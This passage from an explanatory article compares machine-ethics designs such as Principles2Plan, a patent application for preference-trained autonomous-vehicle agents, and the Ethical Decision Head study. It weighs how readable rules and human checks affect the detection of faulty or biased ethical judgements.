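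The model then translates the rules into a planning language, and the user checks the code. An ordinary planner produces one plan with the ethical rules and one without, and the program shows them side by side so that the user can easily see what the rules changed. For example, a vehicle might take an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs a doctor but keep to the permitted route on a leisure trip.

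Principles2Plan turns the rules into penalties attached to actions, so the planner may break a rule if every plan that obeys it has a higher total penalty. This makes the system closer to a weighted sum than to a permissibility filter. This avoids leaving the planner with no permitted plan, but a user who wants an absolute ban would have to make sure the penalty was high enough.

The evaluation comes from earlier work on the method behind the interface. In that work, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion parameters generated rules with a similarity score of 0.82 and produced usable planning code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. Similarity of wording is a weak measure of moral quality, since "notify the doctor" and "do not notify the doctor" have nearly the same wording. Code can also run without errors while expressing the wrong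 rule.

Users must catch such errors, but those best placed to judge the rules may be unable to check the code. Zhong and colleagues intend the system for experts in ethically sensitive fields, who they admit are unlikely to know the planning language. A nurse, for example, might approve a sensible English rule without noticing that the code reverses it. The researchers report no trial with users.

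This type of planner assumes that each action has a known result, so it cannot directly represent the cyclist's 0.15 risk. The system seems better suited to care robots and other machines whose designers can prepare plans in advance.

### A patent application without readable rules

Some recent designs put human judgements directly into a driving policy. *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rathore and Griffith, 2026) is a Texas State University patent application for one such design. According to the copy on the website Goveda, the university filed it in November 2025, and it was published in May 2026. Publication does not mean that a patent office has granted the patent.

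The main claim covers collecting human judgements of driving dilemmas "via a moral machine framework", training a reinforcement-learning agent on them and using the agent's choices to control a vehicle. In a narrower version, a Bradley–Terry model turns people's pairwise comparisons into a strength for each action, much like the patient weights in the kidney-exchange study. The system converts these strengths into "credence values", which it builds into the agent's reward. Other claims add numerical penalties based on utilitarian and deontological theories, and a language model that accounts for demographic differences in people's preferences.

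None of the 20 claims requires a human-readable rule or a human check before the car acts, though a designer could add both. If an agent without such rules learned from Moral Machine answers to favour the young, the designers would have to change the data or the reward and retrain it, because there would be no rule to delete.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. Two students with no training in ethics picked the more ethical of each pair of simulated manoeuvres. A Bradley–Terry model learned a reward from their answers, and that reward supplied 70% of the signal for training an agent that could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers used 200 crash scenarios, 40 of them for testing, and measured how often the agent chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties.

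The agent did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it on a reward they had designed instead of human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because 90.3% is not a possible score on the same 40 scenarios, where 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. But the agent swerved right and never left, although swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A moral preference does not explain this difference unless the scenarios put self-sacrifice on the right. A fault in the learned reward seems at least as likely, and the researchers' own analysis of training suggests that the reward model fitted noise in the raters' answers.

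With only two raters, the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. It does show how hard a learned reward is to diagnose. If GenEth had produced a rule against swerving left, an ethicist could have read it, traced it to particular cases and asked whether those cases were mistaken.

### Which faults remain

The four designs with explicit rules divide the work between people and software in different ways.

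| Design | What the software works out | What stays fixed | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEth | The duties and the rule | The format for cases and rules | Ethicists score and judge cases |
| Rule from public answers | The rule | The features | Experts choose features, the public votes |
| Reason-based agent | Reasons, their order and how to act on them | The method of inferring obligations | A judge corrects the agent |
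| Principles2Plan | Draft rules, code and a plan | The general principles | Users edit and prioritise the rules |

Explicit rules make learned judgement easier to understand, but only if someone examines them. Awad and colleagues printed both of their rules in full, including the unnecessary conditions on age and sex. Reading a rule is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on new cases whose answers people already know, as Dennis and Fisher recommend for ethical policies.

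Biased cases are harder to detect because GenEth finds contradictions, and a prejudice that an ethicist applies consistently produces none. If the ethicist always gave less weight to the autonomy of patients with dementia, the program would learn a coherent rule that did the same. Adding more ethicists would help only if they did not share the prejudice. In the public version, experts can exclude a feature such as sex before the vote, but the majority still decides every dilemma that remains.

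The reason-based agent reduces the need to foresee every situation, because a judge can add a missing reason later. But someone has to notice the failure first, and by then a person in the bridge world may have drowned. If the judge's correction is mistaken, the agent applies the faulty reason wherever the same fact is present. Users of Principles2Plan see the rules before anything happens, but if the language model leaves out an important one, they have to think of it themselves, just as they would if they were writing the rules by hand.

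All four designs also need someone to describe the situation in the terms the rules use. A care robot can detect that a patient has refused a pill, but its sensors cannot measure whether the refusal violates the duty to prevent harm by one degree or by none. In the medication example, that one-degree difference determines whether notifying someone is required or optional.
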